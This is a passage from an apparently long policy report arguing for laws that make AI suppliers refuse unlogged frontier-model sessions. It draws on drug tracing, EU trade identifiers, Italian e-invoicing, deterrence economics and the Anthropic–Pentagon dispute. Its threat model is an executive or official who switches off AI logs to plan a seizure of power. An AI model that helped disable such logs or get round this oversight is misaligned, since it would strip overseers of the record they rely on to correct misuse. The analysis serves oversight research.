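The FDA separately exempted small pharmacies from the package-level rules in June 2024, four months before the staggered exemption. The small-pharmacy exemption runs until 27 November 2026, and the FDA granted it because these pharmacies had described difficulties with the time, cost and staff needed to exchange data. FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2024) defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner has at most 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians in total, so a branch of a large chain does not qualify.

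On 6 August 2026 the FDA extended the exemption by a year, to 27 November 2027, mainly because a study that the act requires was late. The independent study, of whether small pharmacies can obtain, afford and use the necessary technology, was due in May 2022, but more than four years later the FDA was still asking pharmacies to fill in the survey. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* says that the extra year will allow the agency to finish the study, publish the report for comment and hold a public meeting. More than 500 small pharmacies and other dispensers responded to the survey, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), a notice from NCPA, the independent pharmacists' association.

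The exemption also covers businesses when they sell to small pharmacies, so a small pharmacy can accept a bottle whose serial number appears in no file. It must still buy only from authorised sellers, obtain the older kind of tracing data and investigate anything suspicious. But until late 2027, a doubtful package would be easier to sell to a small pharmacy than to a large one.

### The cost of refusing sound medicine

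One sentence in the law Congress passed requires thousands of businesses to refuse drugs that lack the required tracing records. How soon they could apply the strict rule depended on how many sound packages they would have to reject under it.

In a hypothetical batch of 100,000 packages, ten are counterfeit and the check catches all ten. If 10% of the genuine packages have faulty data, buyers will turn away about 10,000 of them, or 1,000 for every fake. At an error rate of 1.5%, they will turn away about 1,500, or 150 for every fake. The number of counterfeits is invented, but with any number, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1.5% removes 85% of the wrongful refusals without letting through any more fakes.

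Many wrongful refusals would do little harm, because the seller could correct the file or the pharmacy could order another bottle, but there may be no other bottle of a scarce drug. The act exempts supplies sent for emergency medical reasons, but under the U.S. Code a shortage counts only if a public health emergency caused it. Without the FDA's delays, a pharmacist who had the last available vials of a cancer drug and a file with the wrong serial numbers would have had no general permission to accept them. The delays gave everyone that permission, including buyers of drugs in plentiful supply.

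A developer that refused unlogged sessions with its own unreleased models would have an easier task than the drug industry. The computer that runs the model could also write the log entry, so the data would not have to pass through three companies and match at every stage. An executive who was wrongly locked out could usually wait for engineers to fix the fault. Nothing in the drug industry's experience suggests that such a rule would need the 14 years between the act and its last deadline. A rule that covered every customer would need more caution, because some customers might be hospitals, which could less easily wait for a fix.

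The act is less helpful for deciding who would refuse unlogged AI use. It applies when a drug changes owners and excludes distribution within a manufacturer or between affiliated companies. This makes sense for medicines, because most patients get a drug only after an outside buyer has purchased it, but an unreleased AI model has no such buyer.

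## Trades without an identifier and invoices without a receipt

Some financial and tax rules also require the record to come first. In the EU, a broker may not trade for a company without an identification code. In Italy, an invoice does not legally exist unless the tax authority's computers accept it.

### The code a client needs before trading

The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company, fund or other organisation that takes part in financial transactions. It links to a public record of the organisation's name, address and owners. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, set up a foundation in 2014 to oversee the bodies that issue the codes. By 2019 there were 33 issuers, including stock exchanges and business registries, according to the FSB's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier*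 (2019). Before publishing a code, the issuer checks the applicant's details against a reliable source such as a business register. In almost every country, a new code cost $65 or less and a one-year renewal $50 or less.

Investment firms in the EU must report their clients' trades to regulators, generally by the end of the next working day. Since 3 January 2018, the rules under MiFIR, the EU's regulation on financial markets, have forbidden a firm to provide a service that would lead to such a report until it has the client's legal entity identifier (LEI). Traders call this "no LEI, no trade". McCann FitzGerald's *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed* points out that the rule applies wherever the client is based, even in countries that don't require an LEI.

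If a family holding company in Singapore has no legal entity identifier (LEI) and asks a broker in Paris to buy €200,000 of shares, the broker must refuse the order. The broker can accept the same order once the company has paid for an LEI and the LEI issuer has checked the company's details.

This gatekeeper duty lets French regulators act through the broker, which they supervise, rather than against the company in Singapore, which they don't supervise and would find hard to fine. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, suggested to the FSB that regulators in this position should make clear that the firms they supervise may not serve such clients.

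The broker itself has to refuse the trade, so a careless one can still trade first and ask for the client's LEI later. For trades after 2 July 2018, regulators' systems automatically check whether the LEI already existed on the trade date, according to *Esma publishes new information regarding the LEI requirements under MiFIR* (2018), a notice from the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen. If a broker traded on Monday 9 July and the client's LEI dated from Thursday 12 July, the report would fail, but the client would already have the shares. The broker could avoid the failed report only by giving a false date or not reporting the trade.

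An LEI identifies the client but contains no information about any particular trade. A broker obtains it once and can then use it for thousands of orders. In the executive test case, the equivalent would be a verified staff account, which the executive already has. A rule requiring such an account would stop anonymous use of a model but would not produce a record of what the executive did on a particular evening.

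### Six months of conditional relief

On 20 December 2017, two weeks before the rule took effect, ESMA (2017) announced six months of relief because some firms would not have LEIs for all their clients in time. A firm could trade for an existing client without an LEI, but only if it first collected the documents it needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. It then had to apply immediately and report the trade once the code arrived, according to *ESMA statement on client LEIs* (2017), a notice from the hedge fund trade association AIMA. The UK regulator, the FCA, had to change a validation rule in its reporting system to accept reports of these trades.

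Each client that traded without an LEI therefore had to be in the process of getting one. The FDA's first drug-tracing delay had no such condition. ESMA also had an easier problem than the FDA, because a company can get an LEI without waiting for its trading partners to rebuild their computer systems.

The relief ended on schedule. ESMA reported in *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) that it and the national regulators had seen a significant increase in the number of clients and issuers with codes. The trade press still called the rule controversial, as in McDowell's *MiFID II LEI grace period to end on 2 July*, but it has lasted. In June 2025 ESMA decided not to amend the technical standard that contains the rule, and chose to review the EU's overlapping reporting rules as a whole.

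### How many companies obtained a code

The figures around the deadline come from Stephan Wolf, then head of the foundation that oversees the system, in *Legal Entity Identifier News* (2018). The 2019 figure comes from the trade publication A-Team Insight.

| Date | LEIs issued worldwide |
|---|---|
| Mid-August 2017 | about 540,000 |
| End of 2017 | about 953,000 |
| 6 January 2018 | more than 1 million |
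| Spring 2019 | more than 1.4 million |

Issuers created 77% of 2017's new codes in the last three months of the year. The daily number peaked at more than 10,000 in December and had fallen to about 600 by 2019.

The rule probably caused most of this rise. The rush came just before the deadline, and growth was greatest in the UK, Germany and the Netherlands, all then EU members. Other changes may have contributed. Revised EU rules on reporting derivatives, which also use the code, took effect in November 2017, and in many countries the price of a code had more than halved since 2016.

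The FSB's comparison of countries supports the same explanation. The FSB found that organisations mostly obtained codes where regulators required them, and much less often where codes were optional. Even in Canada, the EU and the United States, only 2% to 7% of eligible organisations had one.

Many organisations let their codes lapse when the refusal applies only once. They are supposed to confirm their details every year, but a broker may keep trading for a client whose code has lapsed. In January 2019, only 52% of the UK codes due for renewal were up to date. By contrast, ESMA found lapsed codes in fewer than 1% of reports on derivatives, where the parties must keep their own codes current. In India, banks may not renew or increase credit to a large borrower that has no LEI, and the renewal rate was 93%. But Japan reached 92% without an explicit duty to renew, so refusal cannot be the only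 reason organisations keep their codes up to date.

### An invoice on its way through the Italian platform

Value added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. A business charges VAT to its customers, deducts the VAT it has paid to its suppliers and passes the difference to the state. Invoices are the evidence for both amounts. A seller who hides an invoice can keep the tax, and a buyer who forges one can deduct tax that nobody paid.

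Under clearance e-invoicing, a seller must submit each invoice to the tax authority, or to a body it has licensed, before the invoice counts as issued. In Italy, most domestic invoices have had to go through the Sistema di Interscambio (exchange system) since 1 January 2019, according to *Circolare n. 14/E* (2019) from the Agenzia delle Entrate, the Italian tax authority. The requirement covers sales to consumers as well as to businesses, according to *La Fattura Elettronica* from the builders' association ANCE.

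Suppose a timber merchant in Turin sells a furniture maker €10,000 of oak and adds VAT at 22%, which comes to €2,200.

1. The merchant prepares the invoice as a structured file that software can read. The tax authority offers free tools for this, according to Agenzia delle Entrate's *Provvedimento n. 89757* (2018), which contains the technical rules.
2. The merchant sends the file to the platform, normally within 12 days of the sale.
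3. The platform checks the file against the technical rules. If the merchant has signed it electronically, the platform also checks that the signature's certificate is valid.
4. If the file passes, the platform delivers it to the furniture maker and sends the merchant a receipt. If it fails, the merchant gets a rejection notice within five days, and then has five days to correct the file and send it again.

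An invoice that the platform rejects does not legally exist, according to Agenzia delle Entrate's *Risposta n. 103/2024*. The sale is still valid, and the merchant still owes the tax. The furniture maker may already have cut up the oak by the time the merchant submits the invoice. Italian law therefore denies recognition to the invoice without stopping the sale, whereas a browser blocks the page itself.

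That can still be expensive. The tax authority's answer concerned a builder who had worked on a project under the Superbonus, a state subsidy for renovating homes. The builder submitted the invoice on 30 December 2023, and the platform rejected it because of special characters in the text. By the time the builder sent a corrected version in early January, the rate of relief had dropped from 110% of the cost to 70%. On a job costing €100,000, the difference would be €40,000. The authority replied that the invoice would count as issued in 2023 if the builder had resent it within five days of the rejection.

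### Why the buyer wants the receipt

The furniture maker pays €12,200 for the oak and expects to deduct €2,200 of it from the VAT on its own sales. EU law generally allows this only if the buyer holds an invoice. Without one, the furniture maker risks paying 22% more for its wood, so it has good reason to withhold payment until the platform delivers the invoice. This makes the buyer a second refusing party even if it doesn't care about tax evasion, just as the owner of a blocked website may not care about certificate fraud.

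The buyer's refusal is less strict than the platform's. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes allowed a deduction despite formal defects in an invoice, when the buyer could prove the purchase. A buyer may also want a false invoice, because a deduction for oak that nobody delivered is worth as much as one for a real delivery. A well-formed file for an invented sale would probably pass the platform's checks.

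Consumers cannot deduct VAT. A householder who pays a plumber €1,000 in cash, with no invoice, can save €220 in VAT while the plumber hides the income. Neither has a reason to report the other, and the platform has no record of the job. A subsidy such as the Superbonus gives the householder a reason to ask for an invoice, because they would lose the subsidy without one.

Starting on 6 June 2014, Italy forbade public bodies to accept or pay paper invoices, according to a dossier from the Parlamento italiano. This ban puts more pressure on suppliers than a buyer's interest in a deduction does, because a supplier to a ministry doesn't get paid until it has used the platform.

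### What happened to tax revenue

The Italian government expected mandatory electronic invoicing to bring in more than €1.9 billion in 2019 and had already included the money in its budget, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Fattura elettronica e privacy, farmacisti e medici saranno esonerati*. This forecast does not show that the system worked, but it helps explain why the government kept to its deadline despite objections, since a postponement would have caused a budget shortfall. The FDA, by contrast, would have lost no revenue by postponing drug tracing.

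Economists usually measure results by the VAT gap, the difference between the tax the state would collect if everyone complied and the tax it collects. The European Commission estimates that Italy's gap was well below its 2018 level by 2021, but most of the fall came in 2021, not in 2019, when the duty began. Tax inspectors may have needed time to learn to use the data. But the pandemic had also moved spending from cash to cards, the Superbonus had given householders a reason to ask for invoices, and Italy had begun to collect data on shops' till receipts electronically. Almost all businesses had to start using the platform on the same day, so there is no good comparison group to separate its effect from the others.

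The platform probably increased revenue, since it makes an issued invoice much harder to hide. It is uncertain how much of the fall the platform caused, and it has little direct effect on sales made without an invoice.

### Errors and outages

By 18 February 2019, seven weeks after the start, 2.3 million businesses had sent 228 million invoices. The trade site QuiFattura reports that the platform had delays and that 4.43% of submissions failed because of errors. A seller whose invoice failed usually just had to correct and resend it, because the goods could change hands in the meantime. There was also no penalty for January invoices that arrived by the February deadline for settling VAT.

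The leniency that lets shops stay open during an afternoon's outage also limits what the receipt can prevent, because a seller who means to disappear has up to 12 days to do so before anyone expects an invoice.

Brazil is stricter with goods. The seller normally needs the state tax authority's authorisation before the goods leave the warehouse, and a printed summary of the invoice travels with them, so inspectors can stop a lorry whose load has no authorised invoice. This is much closer to refusal at the point of use. Because a failure of the government's computers could hold up deliveries, Brazil has emergency procedures that let sellers ship first and transmit the invoice afterwards. In Mexico, licensed private companies check each invoice and add a digital stamp. If one company breaks down, a business can use another, just as a certificate authority can use another log.

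The Italian platform mainly checks the form of invoices. One company accidentally sent it dozens of invoices that it had already issued on paper in 2017 and 2018, and the platform accepted them all, according to the professional newsletter Sistema Ratio. The tax authority adds checks over time, including one in May 2026 for invoices to groups of companies that share a VAT number. Each new check can catch more mistakes, but it also requires software makers and accountants to update their systems.

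### A state record of private life

In November 2018, before the general e-invoicing duty began, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, told the tax authority, the Agenzia delle Entrate, that the plan posed a high risk to people's rights because it involved processing personal data systematically, in detail and on a large scale, according to ANCE Reggio Calabria's *Fatturazione elettronica, Garante privacy* (2018). The government responded by exempting doctors and pharmacists. In December the tax authority also promised not to store invoices without the explicit consent of the people concerned, according to its press release *E-fattura, pronte le nuove regole con l’ok del Garante*.

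The promise lasted less than a year. A decree of October 2019 provided for the state to keep every invoice file until the end of the eighth year after the relevant tax return. For example, the state would keep an invoice from January 2026 until the end of 2035. The decree also let the financial police use the files for general economic policing as well as tax.

The platform was handling about 2 billion invoices a year by late 2021, slightly under half of them to consumers, according to Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Parere sullo schema di provvedimento del Direttore dell’Agenzia delle entrate* (2021). The data-protection authority examined a sample and found personal details, very few of which help to calculate VAT. Some lawyers' invoices named children facing criminal charges, and private detectives had billed for investigations of unfaithful spouses. Hotel invoices often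 listed who had stayed in a room, and online shops had described sex toys next to the buyer's tax number.

In July 2020 the authority found an earlier storage plan disproportionate and in breach of EU data-protection law. In December 2021 it approved a revised plan on several conditions. The tax authority had to make the descriptions in lawyers' invoices unreadable. It could use invoices to investigate a consumer only if an audit of the seller had led to that consumer's purchase and the invoice itself suggested evasion. This limit did not apply to people claiming tax relief on their spending.

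The data-protection authority also warned that such a large public database would attract other uses. Italy's 2026 budget law introduced one by letting the state's debt collectors see how much a debtor has invoiced each customer over the previous six months, so that they can seize money the customer still owes the debtor. The measure could not start until the tax authority issued implementing rules, as Sistema Ratio's *Pignoramenti su fatture elettroniche e tutele della rottamazione* explains. Collecting tax debts is a legitimate aim, and many Italians would probably support it. But seven years earlier, the tax authority had said that it would not even store the invoices without consent.

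### The platform's receipt and the browser's

An Italian buyer and a web browser both rely on a third party's statement that a record exists, and neither has to investigate the seller or the website. Italy's system handles an average of about 63 invoices a second, which shows that a government can run such a system for a whole economy.

The main difference is who keeps the log. Certificate logs are public and have several operators, while the Italian state runs the only invoice platform, reads what passes through it and decides who else may look. It calculates a fingerprint of each invoice so it can later check whether a copy a taxpayer presents is authentic. Sellers and buyers can keep their own copies, but no outsider can check that the state's collection is complete.

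Public inspection would be impossible for invoices and just as unsuitable for transcripts of AI sessions. But a log can issue a receipt for a text's fingerprint without receiving the text. Italy collects the contents of invoices to compare what buyers and sellers declare. A receipt for an AI session would only have to establish that a record existed before the model answered, so the transcript could be kept elsewhere under tighter control.

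Legal invalidity would have little effect in the executive test case. A rejected invoice hurts the furniture maker because the business needs the state to recognise the document. An executive who asks a model how to weaken a regulator can use the advice whether or not the law recognises the session. Invalidity could matter more to a government official, whose orders and appointments must be legally valid before others will carry them out. A law could void an official decision prepared with a frontier model if the official had no log receipt. However, if the log followed the Italian design, the official's own government would run it.

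## Penalties when the user may control the enforcer

A penalty for a missing record works only if someone can still impose it. A company that skips its logs to save money must expect the same regulator to be there next year. But someone who uses an unlogged model to take power hopes to control that regulator by then, and a government that uses AI may already employ the regulator.

### How penalties deter

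The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). People break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose, so a penalty deters when

p × F > G

Here p is the probability of punishment, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the offence. A 10% chance of a €10 million fine should deter a company about as well as a certain fine of €1 million. Since inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing, a government might prefer to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. But anyone willing to try to seize power probably enjoys risk, and according to Becker, people who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size.

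Large fines also fail to deter people who cannot pay them, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who owns €1 million and might cause €100 million of damage can lose only €1 million, and so takes too little care.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay for harm afterwards with imposing safety rules beforehand. Making people pay afterwards works well when those taking a risk understand it better than a regulator does, and it saves the cost of supervising people who never cause harm. Safety rules work better when offenders could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) also considers physically preventing an act, which can stop people whom no available punishment would deter.

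A seizure of power meets both of Shavell's conditions for acting before harm occurs. Nobody could pay for the harm, and a successful offender would escape punishment. The argument that regulators know less than the parties they regulate has little force here, because a regulator does not need to understand a model well to require a log of who used it.

### An ordinary company

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €20 million by not logging its staff's use of a high-risk system. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be €600 million. If it expects a 10% chance of paying that fine, the expected penalty is €60 million, so logging is cheaper.

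The company breaks even if its chance of being fined is 20/600, or about 3.3%. If it thinks the chance is only 2%, the expected penalty falls to €12 million and the fine no longer deters it. A regulator can correct this by inspecting more often, as long as the company cares about money and expects the regulator to survive.

### Someone seeking power

For an executive who wants to take control of a government, success brings the prize and removes the enforcer. The penalty falls only on failure. The attempt pays if

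s × V > (1 − s) × q × F

where s is the chance of success, V is the value of the prize, q is the chance of punishment after a failure and F is the penalty. Suppose the executive values power at €10 billion and faces a 50% chance of a €600 million penalty after failing. These numbers are invented, and they flatter the law by making the executive pay a fine that would normally fall on the company.

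| Chance of success | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Does the attempt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €100 million | €297 million | No |
| 3% | €300 million | €291 million | Yes |
| 10% | €1 billion | €270 million | Yes |
| 50% | €5 billion | €150 million | Yes |

The attempt is profitable on average if its chance of success is above about 2.9%. Escaping the fine barely lowers this threshold, which would be only 3% if a successful executive still faced the same 50% chance of the fine. The size of the prize matters much more, since a prize of €1 billion would raise the threshold to 23%.

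This result depends mainly on the assumption that the winner keeps the prize. If the enforcer instead survives and, whenever it detects the offence, takes back the power and imposes the fine, then with a 95% chance of detection the attempt is never worthwhile. Even an executive certain of initial success would expect to keep only €500 million of the prize and to pay €570 million in fines. If success removes the enforcer, however, better investigation adds little deterrence, because raising the chance of punishment after a failure from 50% to 95% raises the chance of success needed to make the attempt worthwhile only from 2.9% to 5.4%.

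Larger fines soon reach the limit that Shavell described. To deter an executive with a 10% chance of success, the fine would have to exceed €2.2 billion, which an executive worth €1 billion could not pay. Prison may deter such a person more than a fine. But anyone plotting a coup already risks prison for it, so a further penalty for the missing log adds little deterrence.

Making success less likely is more effective than raising the fine. If a refusal rule forced the planning into a log that others could read, and this cut the executive's chance of success from 10% to 2%, the attempt would no longer be worthwhile, even with the same fine.

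Few people planning a coup would make this calculation, which leaves out conscience, fear and vanity. The calculation also assumes that detection is slow. Unlogged use is an offence from the first session, when the regulator is still in charge, so a penalty imposed within days could come before the seizure of power. But at the drug manufacturer Hisun, inspectors arrived more than a year after staff switched off an audit trail.

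### Accomplices, staff and shareholders

The executive usually needs help from other people, who gain less from success. Suppose an engineer is promised €2 million for switching off the log, to be paid only if the plan succeeds. At a 10% chance of success, the offer is worth €200,000. If the plan fails, the engineer has a 50% chance of losing €1 million in fines and future salary, which makes the expected loss €450,000. Because this exceeds the expected gain, the law would deter the engineer even though it fails to deter the executive.

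The company's shareholders have even less reason to help, because they would pay the corporate fine and have no claim on the prize. The board should therefore want logging to stay on.

A recording duty also makes it easier to object. An engineer who refuses to disable the log can say that the law requires the log, instead of having to suggest that the chief executive is doing something wrong. A company lawyer can say the same without knowing anything about the project.

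This is a good reason to keep penalties, but it depends on the leader needing people who understand what they are doing. An engineer told that the log is down for maintenance may see nothing to object to. An accomplice may also expect protection, which could include a pardon for federal crimes if the plotter is a US president.

AI may reduce the number of people a leader needs to carry out orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) says that several South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. If AI systems replaced such officers, there might be nobody left to refuse or stall. A fine would not deter an AI system that administered the logs, but its developer could train it to refuse an order to disable them.

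### The AI Act's national-security exclusion

The first obstacle to penalising a government is often that the record-keeping duty does not apply to it. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as anyone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of body, so it can cover a defence ministry's private contractor as well as the ministry itself.

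Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the breadth of the Act's national-security exclusion conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court held that a national-security exception covers only purely governmental activity. EU law applies once a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. The AI Act does not make this distinction, and the court could eventually narrow the exclusion to match its rulings.

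Critics also fear that governments will stretch the term "national security" to cover matters such as border management. EU countries have no common definition of it, and the court's definition overlaps with public security, which EU law does regulate. The court separates the two mainly by how serious and specific the threat is. This test may help a judge reviewing an emergency afterwards, but a developer cannot easily apply it before selling a system.

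The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a system that serves both an intelligence agency and the ordinary police must comply with the Act. Vogiatzoglou therefore expects suppliers to need two versions of such a system, and doubts that a version built only to avoid the Act would be profitable. This is less reassuring for frontier models, because at least one developer already makes a separate version. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon has used "Claude Gov", a set of Anthropic models dedicated to national-security users, since March 2025.

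Defenders of the exclusion say that military AI has its own rules. Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who points out that procurement, certification and operational standards are mandatory in practice. Gambula adds that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi replies that a check at that point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers built the system. Access logs have the same problem, since nobody can later record sessions held under the exclusion.

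The exclusion might not protect an official who misuses an exempt system. If a minister's aide used an intelligence agency's model to plan the removal of a political rival, that use would not serve national security, so the Act could arguably apply to it. The logging duties would still apply only if the system were high-risk. Someone would also have to discover what the aide had asked, and the Act would not have required the agency to keep a log that could show it.

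### Contracts that require deletion

The supplier may be unable to keep a second copy of the log. Forethought observes that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep the government's prompts or the model's answers. This is one reason it thinks companies are badly placed to police how governments use their models.

Governments have a good reason to ask AI suppliers not to keep logs. An intelligence agency's questions can reveal whom it is watching and what it does not know, and foreign spies would try to steal them from the supplier. The contract can still let the agency keep its own log, but it removes the supplier's copy, which the agency could not alter.

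Under Anthropic's even stricter arrangement with the Pentagon, the company could not see the department's prompts. A limited safeguard in Claude Gov gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the safeguard could not block requests. The contract contained Anthropic's restrictions on military use, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic therefore could not have refused an unlogged session even if the contract had required a log.

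Forethought also notes that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. During that time, some officials could have abilities that almost nobody outside the developer could match or examine.

Forethought proposes that Congress require comprehensive logging of government AI use and designate the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance. Forethought suggests using the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway. It accepts that some of its proposed rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Logging seems one of the less burdensome safeguards by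 that standard, because a log can remain classified and need not noticeably delay an operation.

### AI logs under federal records law

Some AI logs are probably federal records already. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business, if it is worth preserving as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information it contains. If an official asks a model for ways to carry out an order and then chooses one, the log of that exchange documents a decision.

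Other exchanges are less clear. An agency could treat a chat as temporary working material and delete it as soon as its approved retention schedule allowed. Designating all such logs as federal records would settle whether they count, but Congress would also have to specify how long agencies must keep them. Current law requires agency heads to document their decisions and activities adequately, but it does not expressly require a log of every AI session. Designating logs as records without requiring agencies to create them would therefore leave the most important gap open.

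If someone unlawfully removes or destroys federal records, the head of the agency must notify the Archivist of the United States, who runs the National Archives, and seek to recover the records through the attorney general. If the agency head does not act, the archivist must ask the attorney general to seek their recovery and tell Congress. Under a separate criminal statute, an official who wilfully destroys records in their custody can go to prison for up to three years and lose their office.

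Recovery does not help if no computer stored the conversation. Outsiders can do little to compel recovery either. In *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), the Supreme Court held that private parties cannot sue under the act to recover records. In *Armstrong v. Bush* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed them to challenge an agency head's or the archivist's failure to seek the attorney general's help, but the attorney general would still decide whether to go to court.

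A president can dismiss the agency head, the archivist and the attorney general. If an official skips the log on the president's instructions, the probability of punishment in Becker's formula may therefore be close to zero while that president is in office. A later administration could prosecute, unless the president had pardoned the official. The president's own records fall under a different law, the Presidential Records Act, which gives the president more control over them.

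The notice to Congress is the most useful part of this arrangement, because the president cannot dismiss Congress. Legislators can hold hearings and withhold funding, but only after someone tells them that records are missing.

### A supplier that set conditions

If the officials who punish missing records answer to the user, a supplier could make logging a condition of sale. No frontier developer is known to have tried this with the Pentagon, but Anthropic set two other conditions, and the resulting dispute shows the risk a supplier takes by setting conditions.

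Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

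Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two statutes. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers.

#### The two sides' arguments

The government argued that a private company should not have a say in lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, warned that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the questioning raised doubts about whether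 the company would make its software stop working.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that operations become uncertain when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. This is a serious point, because a commander cannot plan safely around software whose maker might object during an operation, and voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a government.

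Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks on its own, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It said it could not access or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It also suggested that the exchange about the operation had been a misunderstanding, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

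#### What it cost Anthropic

The company told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for work with the FDA. By comparison, its main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years.

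The actual damage seems to have been much smaller so far. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the measures on 26 March, and the government noted that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. Officials also continued to discuss the Mythos model with the company. The Justice Department read one of the two designations more narrowly than Hegseth's announcement did. It told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

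#### The rulings

The two statutes led to two cases with different results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company did not meet the first statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic might interfere with a running model, and argued instead that the company might deliver a corrupted new version.

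On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority found it enough that a supplier might control a product so as to deny some of its functions, even without bad motives or secrecy. The majority noted that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions indefinitely.

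The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

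#### Consequences for a logging condition

A supplier that made logging a condition of use would be asking for less than Anthropic did, because logging would not rule out any use. But if its model refused to answer whenever logging was off, the supplier would have built in a means of denying the government a function. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could argue that this was also a supply-chain risk, even if the supplier had announced it openly.

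Even Judge Lin's ruling would not make the government accept a supplier's logging requirement. She held that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, as long as it did not unlawfully punish the others. A department that disliked logging could buy from a competitor that did not require it.

A statute would strengthen the supplier's position. The Pentagon demanded Claude for all lawful uses. If Congress prohibited unlogged use, that demand would no longer cover it, and a supplier that refused an unlogged session would be applying Congress's condition instead of its own.

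## What a law refusing unlogged frontier AI use would need

A law that ordered suppliers to refuse unlogged sessions would make them gatekeepers, parties who can stop someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold such parties liable for wrongs they did not commit, as it sometimes does with accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Kraakman's theory helps to identify who could refuse an unlogged session and how that refusal might fail.

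### When a gatekeeper works

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing a gatekeeper duty. In plainer words, they are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
2. Private gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
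4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people whom a gatekeeper inconveniences or turns away.

An attempt to take power meets the first condition, because a fine does little to deter someone who expects to control the enforcer. It also meets the second, because a developer gains little by blocking its own chief executive. The third condition is much harder to meet when the wrongdoer runs the company.

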